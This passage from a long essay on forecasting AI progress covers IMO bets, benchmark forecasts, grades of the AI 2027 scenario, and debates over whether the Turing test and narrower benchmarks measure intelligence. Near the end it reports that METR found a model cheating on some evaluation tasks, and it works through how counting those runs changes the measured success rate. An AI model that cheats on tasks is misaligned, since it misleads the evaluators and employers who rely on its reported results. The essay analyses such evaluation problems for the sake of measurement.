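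Christiano had taken his definition from the IMO Grand Challenge, which called for open-source software and formal, computer-checkable proofs. OpenAI's proofs were in ordinary English, so on a strict reading the July result would not have counted. The Manifold market dropped the open-source condition, and a trader in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reported that Christiano would concede whether the system used formal or ordinary language. Other forecasters settled such points in advance. The bettor in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* specified that closed-source systems counted and named a person to settle disputes. Another Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, allowed both formal and informal proofs, applied the same time limits as for human contestants and required a report within a month of the contest.

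Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads, and set a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought this was more likely than a gold medal, because some problems that are hard for people have short proofs that a machine can find. In July 2025, however, OpenAI reported that its model had solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, but not the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule.

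### Forecasts a year ahead

More recent forecasts cover shorter periods, and some have been much closer. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast results for the end of the year, and 421 replied. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) compares their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks. The last column of this table shows how far off a forecast of no change would have been. If OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on a benchmark while the survey was being prepared, the starting score includes o3's result.

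| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Result | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
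| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

The median forecast beat "no change" on all five benchmarks, unlike the individual forecasts in the tournament. This is partly because these questions concerned fast-moving scores, for which "no change" is a bad guess. The forecasters were also unusually ready to expect rapid progress. Many were early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. On SWE-bench Verified, they overestimated progress.

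The forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but actual revenue reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, though Epoch AI calculates that using the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have removed only part of the error. They also expected about 2 per cent of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did.

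Another four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers posed by its models. The forecasters gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for the ability to act autonomously and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for answering 50 per cent each time. Nobody could settle the fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. It was the only one of the survey's eleven questions to fail in this way, because it relied on a company to keep publishing a rating, much as other questions had relied on the Loebner Prize.

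The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *LiveCodeBench Pro*, reported that the best model solved none of the hard problems without outside tools. The median expert on the panel expected a best score of 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. The forecast for 2026 was therefore at least 19 points too low.

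The miss looks smaller when counted in problems because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15. GPT-5.2 solved five, while 14 per cent would be about two. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. With so few problems, GPT-5.2's long-run success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 58 per cent. The forecast was still wrong, since the panel was predicting the best score, whether or not luck contributed to it. But the miss isn't good evidence that AI had advanced by five years in a few weeks.

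The panel also forecast where a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, would stand at the end of 2026. METR's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes four times out of five. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

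That was already above the public's forecast, with almost eight months left in the year. If the horizon kept doubling about every seven months, the average pace of METR's horizons from 2019 to 2025, it would reach nearly 7 hours by the end of December, about twice the experts' forecast. The forecast can't be scored until the year ends, and progress may pause after one model well above the trend.

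### Grading a whole scenario

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario for AI development up to the end of 2027, with many numerical predictions. The project grades it by comparing the pace of actual progress with the pace in the scenario. At a pace of 50 per cent, progress that takes six months in the scenario takes twelve in reality. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace in 2025 at roughly 65 per cent.

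The figure depends on how the project averages its results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75 per cent and the median 84. The project prefers to average by category so that computing power doesn't dominate, although this makes the score worse.

OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, a little more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, rather than by June as forecast. Progress on METR's 80 per cent time horizon ran at 66 per cent of the pace on the project's published graph, but that graph contained an error, and it ran at 104 per cent of the pace the project's model implied. Readers in 2025 saw the mistaken graph, so 66 per cent is the fairer grade for the published forecast, though 104 per cent is more useful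 for judging the model.

Two graders also disagreed about the same benchmark forecast. In the scenario, AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72. The project gave the best result as 74.5 per cent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) called the forecast "remarkably close", because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 82 per cent by the end of September. It also gave Opus 4.1 a score of 80 per cent. The two Opus 4.1 scores probably come from different test settings, since companies sometimes report a second, higher score for a model that attempts each problem several times. The graders also measured success differently. A score of 82 is only three points short of 85, whereas a rise from 72 to 74.5 is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Anyone forecasting a benchmark score should therefore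 specify the test settings and the exact deadline.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, and its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement may come from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had gone badly. The largest error was on public concern about AI, which the project measured with an opinion survey. The project said that AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier, whatever the survey shows, and wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. It still counted the prediction as a miss, though Kurzweil might have marked one like it correct.

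Predictions about longer trends take longer to settle, even when they come from a detailed text. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions, with three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. "On track" is a provisional grade, so after two years only the failed prediction, that open-source models would fade, has anything like a final verdict. The scorecard states in advance what evidence would change each grade, which limits later reinterpretation.

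### The same target in different words

Forecasters asked about a broad target instead of a benchmark can give very different dates for what seems to be the same event. AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers described machines that can do all human work in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" meant that machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

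An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, let alone for another 69 years. The questions also differed in ways other than their definitions, which may explain part of the gap. Respondents considered particular occupations one by one before answering about all labour, which may have brought the difficult ones to mind. Only those asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Whatever the cause, a gap of 69 years is much too large to reflect a difference in the technology described. Anyone who quotes one of these dates as "when researchers expect human-level AI" is choosing between two answers from the same survey.

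The Forecasting Research Institute tried to make a broad target checkable in its 2026 survey. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Because this would be hard to test, the question depends on whether most of the panel agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median year of 2050.

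A headline can easily omit the condition "if it does happen". Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, an expert with these views would give it an even chance of happening by the late 2050s. Because a vote settles the question, forecasters are also partly predicting an opinion, like the traders who had to guess Toews's verdict. Readers noted in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* that the institute had to revise an earlier report after an error over a question framed this way. The 2022 tournament had used a simpler method, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

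### Bias, calibration and when to update

Forecasters who know the size and direction of past errors can try to correct for them. The most consistent error in this record is that general forecasters underestimated how well language models would do on mathematics and exam questions between 2021 and 2025. But the direction of the error depends on who is forecasting and what they are forecasting. The 421 forecasters of 2025 and the AI Futures Project both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and the growth of public concern, and Hypermind's forecasters overestimated progress on misleading images.

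If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in twenty of the outcomes they give a 5 per cent chance should occur. Steinhardt used this standard to check the tournament's forecasts for 2024 before the results were in. Superforecasters had given the best MATH and MMLU scores a 5 per cent chance of exceeding certain levels. By August 2023 the Metaculus crowd put those chances at 25 per cent for MATH and 50 per cent for MMLU. For the levels to which domain experts had given a 5 per cent chance, the crowd's figures were 15 and 30 per cent. Both groups had made their ranges too narrow at the top, and Steinhardt suspects that most novices do the same.

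Such a check is impossible when forecasters don't state probabilities. For example, the yearly State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts for the following year as 33 hits (48 per cent), 13 partial hits and 23 misses. How good that record is depends on how bold the forecasts were.

Deciding how far one new result should change a forecast is harder. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, predicted that METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. The following month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

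If progress from five hours to 24 had been steady, a model released at the same time as Opus 4.6 would have reached about seven. METR's estimate of twelve suggests faster progress, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so seven was still plausible. Cotra also took into account that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and that AI agents had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could make tasks long enough to measure it. Her January forecast could therefore be badly wrong by an amount nobody can measure.

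The AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months, and its authors' expected dates moved later during 2025. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that can replace a company's human programmers. He did so partly because of results from new models and a new version of METR's measure. New results are a good reason to update, but a revised measure can move the date even if the models are no better than people thought.

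Checking the parts of a forecast can also reveal an error when the forecast itself won't be settled for decades. Cotra's earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive rested on assumptions about spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of algorithms. According to a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the first two held up well, but algorithms improved by about 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent she had assumed. She could correct that number years before anyone knew the final answer, which would not be possible with a forecast that gave only a date, such as "human-level AI by 2050".

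### No like-for-like comparison

None of this establishes that people forecast milestones more accurately than they forecast the Turing test. Most of the milestone forecasts here looked one to four years ahead, whereas Turing looked fifty years ahead and Kurzweil, in 1999, looked thirty. Errors tend to grow with distance. The forecasters also differed, as did the information they had. Benchmark forecasters can usually extrapolate from past scores, but nobody has run the same Turing test every year with the same kind of judges.

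Accurate short-range forecasts don't show whose long-range forecasts to believe either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the questions settled so far and beliefs about risks over the coming century. In the survey for 2025, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The two groups could agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about their consequences.

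A fair comparison would give the same forecasters both kinds of question, with the same deadlines and equally detailed rules, but none of these studies did that. If the true average Brier scores were 0.20 for milestones and 0.25 for Turing tests, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, a study would need about 390 independent questions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are nowhere near that many different Turing tests to ask about. A Turing test also becomes a milestone once a question writer has fixed the judges, the number of games, the winning score and the date, so the study would mostly be comparing one set of milestones with another.

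## Does a checkable criterion measure what people want to know?

Anyone can check whether a program won 94 of 200 games or scored 85 per cent on a benchmark, but most people want to know whether machines can think or do a programmer's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats it as a separate, conceptual question whether anybody should conclude that a machine has some degree of thought if an average interrogator really had no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes.

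Passing a test is good evidence that a machine has an ability if machines with that ability are much more likely to pass than machines without it. If both are equally likely to pass, a pass is no evidence of the ability, however carefully the rules are written.

### The case for conversation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the test as a broad measure in his 1985 chapter "Can Machines Think?". He used an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which a committee denies a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Readers know at once that "they" means the group. If the last words are "feared violence" instead, "they" means the committee. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, so readers rely on what they know about committees and demonstrations. A judge can test any such knowledge without warning, so Dennett thought that a machine that could cope with unrestricted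 conversation could also do a great many other intelligent things.

Dennett compared the Turing test to a quick test for a great city, which a city passes if a visitor on a random day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a difficult French fish dish. A city that offers all this nearly always offers much more, but the test works only if nobody sets up a town to pass it. Dennett pointed out that a small town could pass by hiring some athletes, musicians and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

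In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett later compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which turns a delicate judgement about whether the ball went through into an indisputable result. The comparison holds once somebody has fixed the test's rules, but people have disputed nearly every pass claimed without them.

Kurzweil makes a stronger claim than Dennett. In the statements that he and Kapor published with their bet, Kurzweil argues that a judge can move quickly between subjects and so touch on all human knowledge. He thinks no set of tricks simpler than human-level intelligence would let a machine pass a "properly designed" test. This puts the second probability close to zero, but the claim depends heavily on the phrase "properly designed". If a machine passed by tricks, Kurzweil could blame the design, so no result could refute the claim. It becomes testable only when he commits to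 a particular design, as he did in the bet.

There is some experimental support for the idea that imitation draws on general ability. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had nine language models imitate one another. In each game, a model B questions a hidden partner, which is either another copy of B or a model A with instructions to imitate B. A passes if

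Pr[B answers correctly] ≤ ½ + ε,

where ε is a small margin above guessing. The scores from these games ranked the models much as standard benchmarks do, even though the games used no fixed set of questions. That is a point in favour of Dennett's view, although nine models are few, and a model might do well because it knows its rivals' habits. The experiment also compares language models only with each other. It can't show whether a machine with no thought at all would fail.

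### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described in detail a machine that uses stored replies, an idea Shannon and McCarthy had raised in 1956. In an hour-long test, people can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences. Block imagines a large team of programmers who go through them all and keep every conversation in which one party's replies make sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write down what a particular person, such as somebody's Aunt Bertha, would say.

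When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth. It can answer sensibly whatever the judge types, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply it gives, such as a pun.

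Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He gives the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Onlookers take him for a genius until they learn his method.

Most people's first objection is the size of the list. Block himself supposes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives

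(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations,

far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because his target is a definition of intelligence. As Copeland said of the 1956 objection, that leaves the test standing as a criterion. The lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) separate having excellent evidence for a claim from the claim's being true. Smoke is excellent evidence of fire even though a stage machine can make smoke. Llama-3.1-405B, which passed in San Diego, holds about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, so it can't be searching a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. It must produce its replies in some far more economical way, though this leaves open whether that way counts as thinking.

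Block's more practical version of the argument is harder to answer. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them might manage with a modest store of replies and some tricks like ELIZA's. He also complains that a test decided by human judges makes intelligence depend on how gullible they are. Speakers at a Royal Society meeting for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper had the same worry. The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* reports that they agreed fairly unanimously that the test means little, because people very readily see minds in mindless things. The computer scientist Alan Kay compared this tendency to being moved by a marionette while knowing it is made of wood.

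The San Diego games with ELIZA give some measure of this gullibility. They suggest that an unthinking machine has a fair chance of fooling any one judge in a short chat, but very little chance of reaching parity over hundreds of games. They don't show how well a much more elaborate unthinking machine would do.

### Failing for the wrong reason

The cognitive scientist Robert French raised the opposite worry in 1990, that an intelligent machine might fail. He imagined a judge asking players to rate "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, and then for air-filled bags that people wear on their feet to walk on water. People's ratings follow a pattern because they share years of associations with sounds, feet and breakfast, though few could explain their answers. French argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could reproduce the pattern. On his view, the test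 detects whether something has lived as a human does, so even a highly intelligent machine that hasn't would fail.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove a simple version of this point. Suppose that every copy of an agent knows a password and asks its partner for it. An imitator that has never met the agent will fail, however able it is, because it doesn't know the password. If it can question a copy beforehand, it can learn the password and imitate the agent perfectly without becoming any more able.

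If French is right, we learn little about a machine's intelligence when it fails the test. A pass would be impressive, since it would require both intelligence and human experience. But language models have weakened his premise, because they learn from text written by people with bodies and can pick up many human associations from it. The San Diego judges were particularly bad at telling machines from people when they asked about human experiences. A direct test of French's idea would compare a machine's ratings with those of many people, which none of the trials described earlier did.

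Kapor used a similar argument in 2002 to predict that machines would fail. He wrote that people have bodies, senses and emotions, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit, so nobody has written it down. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because those rely on stored facts. But a machine that learnt by reading a library, he argued, would lack the knowledge that a smart judge would probe. Kurzweil expected a machine with basic language skills to acquire the rest by reading all human literature and millions of websites.

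So far, text seems to contain more of this knowledge than Kapor expected, since it has been enough for machines to pass fifteen-minute tests with ordinary judges. But Kapor specified a smart judge "bent on exposing" the machine, and the rock climbers who found a model unconvincing about fear are a small piece of evidence for his view. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* restates the objection for current models, which learn patterns from text without lived experience to ground them. If a machine passed the two-hour test anyway, someone who holds this view could accept that conversation doesn't require a body. Or they could say that the machine talks well about warmth without knowing what warmth is, but then their objection would no longer predict anything that a written test could check.

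Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that imitating people is a bad goal for research, just as imitating birds had been a bad goal for people who wanted to fly. A program that hides its skill at arithmetic to seem human is a worse tool than one that doesn't. According to The New World, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus likewise said at the Royal Society meeting that imitation "is not the essence of intelligence".

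Dennett's writings contain a good reply on Turing's behalf. Oscar Firschein's *Turing Tests* (1986), a message to an AI mailing list, reports Dennett's view that people had misunderstood and misused the test. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett described it as a "conversation-stopper" that others had put to an unintended use. Turing wanted to end a fruitless argument about the word "think", and he never asked laboratories to spend decades on impersonation. This reply is less helpful to forecasters, because if companies train their models to be useful rather than to pass for human, the date of the first pass depends partly on when somebody decides to write a good persona prompt.

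### The *Nature* commentary

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues argued that it does, using Turing test results as part of their evidence. They defined general intelligence informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and they did not rely on any single test. According to Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they arranged the evidence in three levels. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. The middle level includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the top level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third.

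They also argued that it is only fair to judge machines as people judge one another. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their point that people infer each other's intelligence from behaviour and conversation, without examining how anyone's brain works. Using many kinds of evidence does help with Block's practical worry, because tricks that get a machine through small talk are unlikely to also earn it an olympiad medal.

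Philosophers who commented on the philosophy news site Daily Nous were mostly unpersuaded. Daniel Story noted that the definition refers to what humans can do, yet when critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen and colleagues call this anthropocentric bias. They had pointed out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. That example shows that intelligence doesn't need much movement, but not which tasks belong to "almost all cognitive tasks". Without a list, two people can apply the definition to the same model and disagree.

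Tim Maudlin, another commenter, returned to the lookup table and added an argument about evidence. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but if she learns that the shop also stocks very good imitations, she can no longer rely on a glance. Similarly, fluent answers from a person are good evidence of intelligence because everyone knows roughly what sort of thing a person is, but the same answers from a language model are not enough, because engineers built it by a quite different route. This is a fair reply to the charge of bias, since a thing's origin is reasonable to consider. Maudlin went further and wrote that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen disagree about.

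Vannacci (2026) objected in a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, that humans and language models are not comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the mind works, whereas engineers know that a language model predicts the next piece of text, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without mentioning intelligence. Showing otherwise would require evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for what the system does. It is hard to see how any computer could meet that condition, because a computer's mechanism always accounts for its output. Neuroscientists may one day explain every human sentence by the activity of neurons, and people would presumably still be intelligent. Leon Bergen, one of the four researchers, also disputes how much anyone knows. Johnson quotes him as saying "we do not understand why we were successful".

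The most detailed criticism came from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply in *Nature*. They argue that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of "artificial general intelligence", which used to be reliable competence in new and varied situations. They cite Eugene Goostman as proof that a program can pass a Turing test because its judges are gullible. They also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but people lowered their confidence when there was little evidence, while the models' confidence stayed high.

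That experiment is directly relevant to the two probabilities, because matching answers in it came from different habits of judgement. Some of their other evidence is weaker. Studies from 2023 of which tasks AI could automate provide little information about models released in 2026, and slow adoption by firms may have causes other than the models' limits. Their best point is that most tests don't measure reliability under unfamiliar conditions. Forecasters could write questions about this, such as how far a model's score drops when somebody rewrites the problems.

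*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the commentary, criticizes the question more than the argument, and objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same. Human-level intelligence covers many abilities, and a machine can have some of them without the others. The two sides largely agree about which tests the models have passed. Another olympiad medal would probably not have changed anyone's answer, and a forecast that "AI will reach human-level intelligence by 2026" would still have been just as contested.

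### Narrower tests

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a replacement for the Turing test that needs no judges and no deception. His Winograd Schema Challenge, named after the author of the sentence about the parade permit, consists of questions of the same type. In one, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the machine must say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Each question has one right answer, and guessing gets about 50 per cent right. The designers tried to choose questions that a program could not answer by counting which words tend to occur together.

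By 2019 language models with extra training on similar sentences were answering more than 90 per cent correctly. Few researchers concluded that machines now had common sense, because the same models still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. A score of 90 per cent had seemed good evidence of common sense because nobody knew how to get one without it. Once researchers knew of another way, they had good reason to think less of the test, as they had with chess.

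SWE-bench Verified looks much closer to something people care about. It has 500 bugs from real software, and a model solves a problem when its fix passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4 per cent) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a function name that the instructions never mention.

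Those 82 problems make up 16.4 per cent of the benchmark. If the faulty tests rejected every correct repair, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent. The AI Digest's forecasters and the AI Futures Project had both predicted higher scores than that for 2025. A model can exceed 84 per cent if it has seen the original repairs and copies their details, and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect memory as much as skill, even though anyone could check the score to a tenth of a point.

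The unfamiliar puzzles in the ARC series of tests are meant to make memory useless. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* introduces ARC as part of a search for measures that nobody can hack, at a time when GPT-4.5 could pass for human but top models still miscounted the letters in "strawberry". In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, the researcher Hector Zenil objects that ARC's visual puzzles also require a system to behave like a human, which was French's complaint about the Turing test.

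The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A forecast that some system would reach 90 per cent by the end of 2026 had come true only with the second harness.

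Both scores are valid. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike, and the foundation uses its figure for that purpose. The other score is more relevant to someone who wants to know what OpenAI's whole system can do. The same issue arose with GPT-4.5 in San Diego, where a persona prompt doubled its win rate.

When METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it gave three different time horizons, depending on how it counted runs in which the model had cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take an expert eight hours. It succeeds honestly in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success and 40% if it counts as failure.

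| Treatment of cheating | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Left out | 40 / 70 = 57% |
| Counts as success | 70 / 100 = 70% |

This model's 50 per cent time horizon is therefore shorter than eight hours in the first row and longer in the other two. An employer who wants reliable work should use the first row. A researcher who wants to know what the model could do if it never cheated might prefer the second, although the model may have cheated on the tasks that were hardest for it.

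### Breadth against checkability

A forecaster who starts with "Can AI do a programmer's job?" might replace it with "Can AI repair faults in real software?", then with a score on SWE-bench Verified, and finally with a score from one attempt per problem on a stated harness by a stated date. Each version is easier to settle than the one before but leaves out more of the job. The final version doesn't measure whether AI can talk to customers or decide what to build.

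Some people keep the broad question and appoint someone to answer it. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an independent expert panel would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI has done so, and asks how the experts would decide. Anyone forecasting the panel's verdict would have the same difficulty as the traders who had to guess Toews's.

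Narrow tests can also be gamed, as Dennett's small town illustrates. Once a score matters, companies have a reason to train for it, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues say companies increasingly do. The score then rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Secret or newly written problems reduce this effect without making the question vaguer, so question writers don't always have to give up relevance to gain clarity. But no single test covers a whole job or conversation.

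In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied experts' excuses, and the journalist Dan Gardner suggest a way around this. Forecasters should ask several small questions that each bear on the large one, instead of looking for one perfect question. Tetlock and Gardner compare the answers to the dots in a pointillist painting, which make a picture only when seen together.

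Suppose the large question is whether a machine will be able to converse as well as an educated adult by the end of 2029. A group might contain these four questions, each of which would need full rules like those in the draft for 200 games.

- **Strangers.** Does a program win at least 94 of 200 two-hour games against human players?
- **Specialists.** Does it win at least 94 of 200 such games when the judges and foils all share a pursuit, such as rock climbing?
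- **Memory.** After ten conversations spread over a month, does it recall at least as many of its partner's earlier remarks as a human partner does?
- **Explanation.** Do students who learn a topic by typing to it score at least as well in an exam as students who type to a trained tutor?

The next step is to estimate the probability of a yes if the machine has the broad ability, and the probability of a yes if it doesn't. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and a yes should multiply the odds that the machine has the ability by that ratio. A no multiplies the odds by the same kind of ratio, calculated from the probabilities of a no. All the figures in this table are invented.

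| Question | Chance of yes with the ability | Chance of yes without it | Effect of a yes | Effect of a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | 0.9 | 0.6 | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Specialists | 0.8 | 0.2 | × 4 | × 0.25 |
| Memory | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 2 | × 0.33 |
| Explanation | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 2 | × 0.33 |

A reader who thinks the broad ability is as likely as not starts with odds of 1 to 1. If all four answers are yes, the odds become

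1.5 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 24 to 1, or 96 per cent.

If the machine beats strangers but fails with specialists and gets a yes on the other two, the odds are 1.5 × 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If it beats strangers and fails everything else, the odds are about 0.04 to 1, or 4 per cent. A headline saying a machine had "passed the Turing test" would be accurate in all three cases.

The multiplication assumes that the answers are independent given the broad ability, and they probably aren't, since a model with a good memory may also be a better tutor. If the memory and explanation questions always had the same answer, a reader should count only one of them, and four yeses would give odds of 12 to 1, or 92 per cent. Adding ten more questions about memory would make the group look more thorough but add little information.

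Nobody can check the invented probabilities directly either, because people can observe the broad ability only through tests. Writing the probabilities down in advance is still useful. Someone who gives the test with strangers a ratio of 1.5 before the result can't fairly call it decisive afterwards, and someone who gives it 10 can't fairly call it trivial. Question writers can also drop a question once it stops being informative. A five-minute game with strangers would be a poor choice for them, because models that lack the broad ability could probably win it too.

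The same method shows why more testing has done little to settle whether machines think. Kurzweil believes that a machine without human-level intelligence would almost never pass a properly designed test. If he put that chance at 5 per cent, and the chance for a machine with such intelligence at 90 per cent, a pass would multiply his odds that the machine has it by 18. Maudlin holds that good typed answers from a computer are not enough to show intelligence, so his multiplier might be close to 1. If both started at even odds, the same pass would move Kurzweil to 95 per cent and leave Maudlin near 50.
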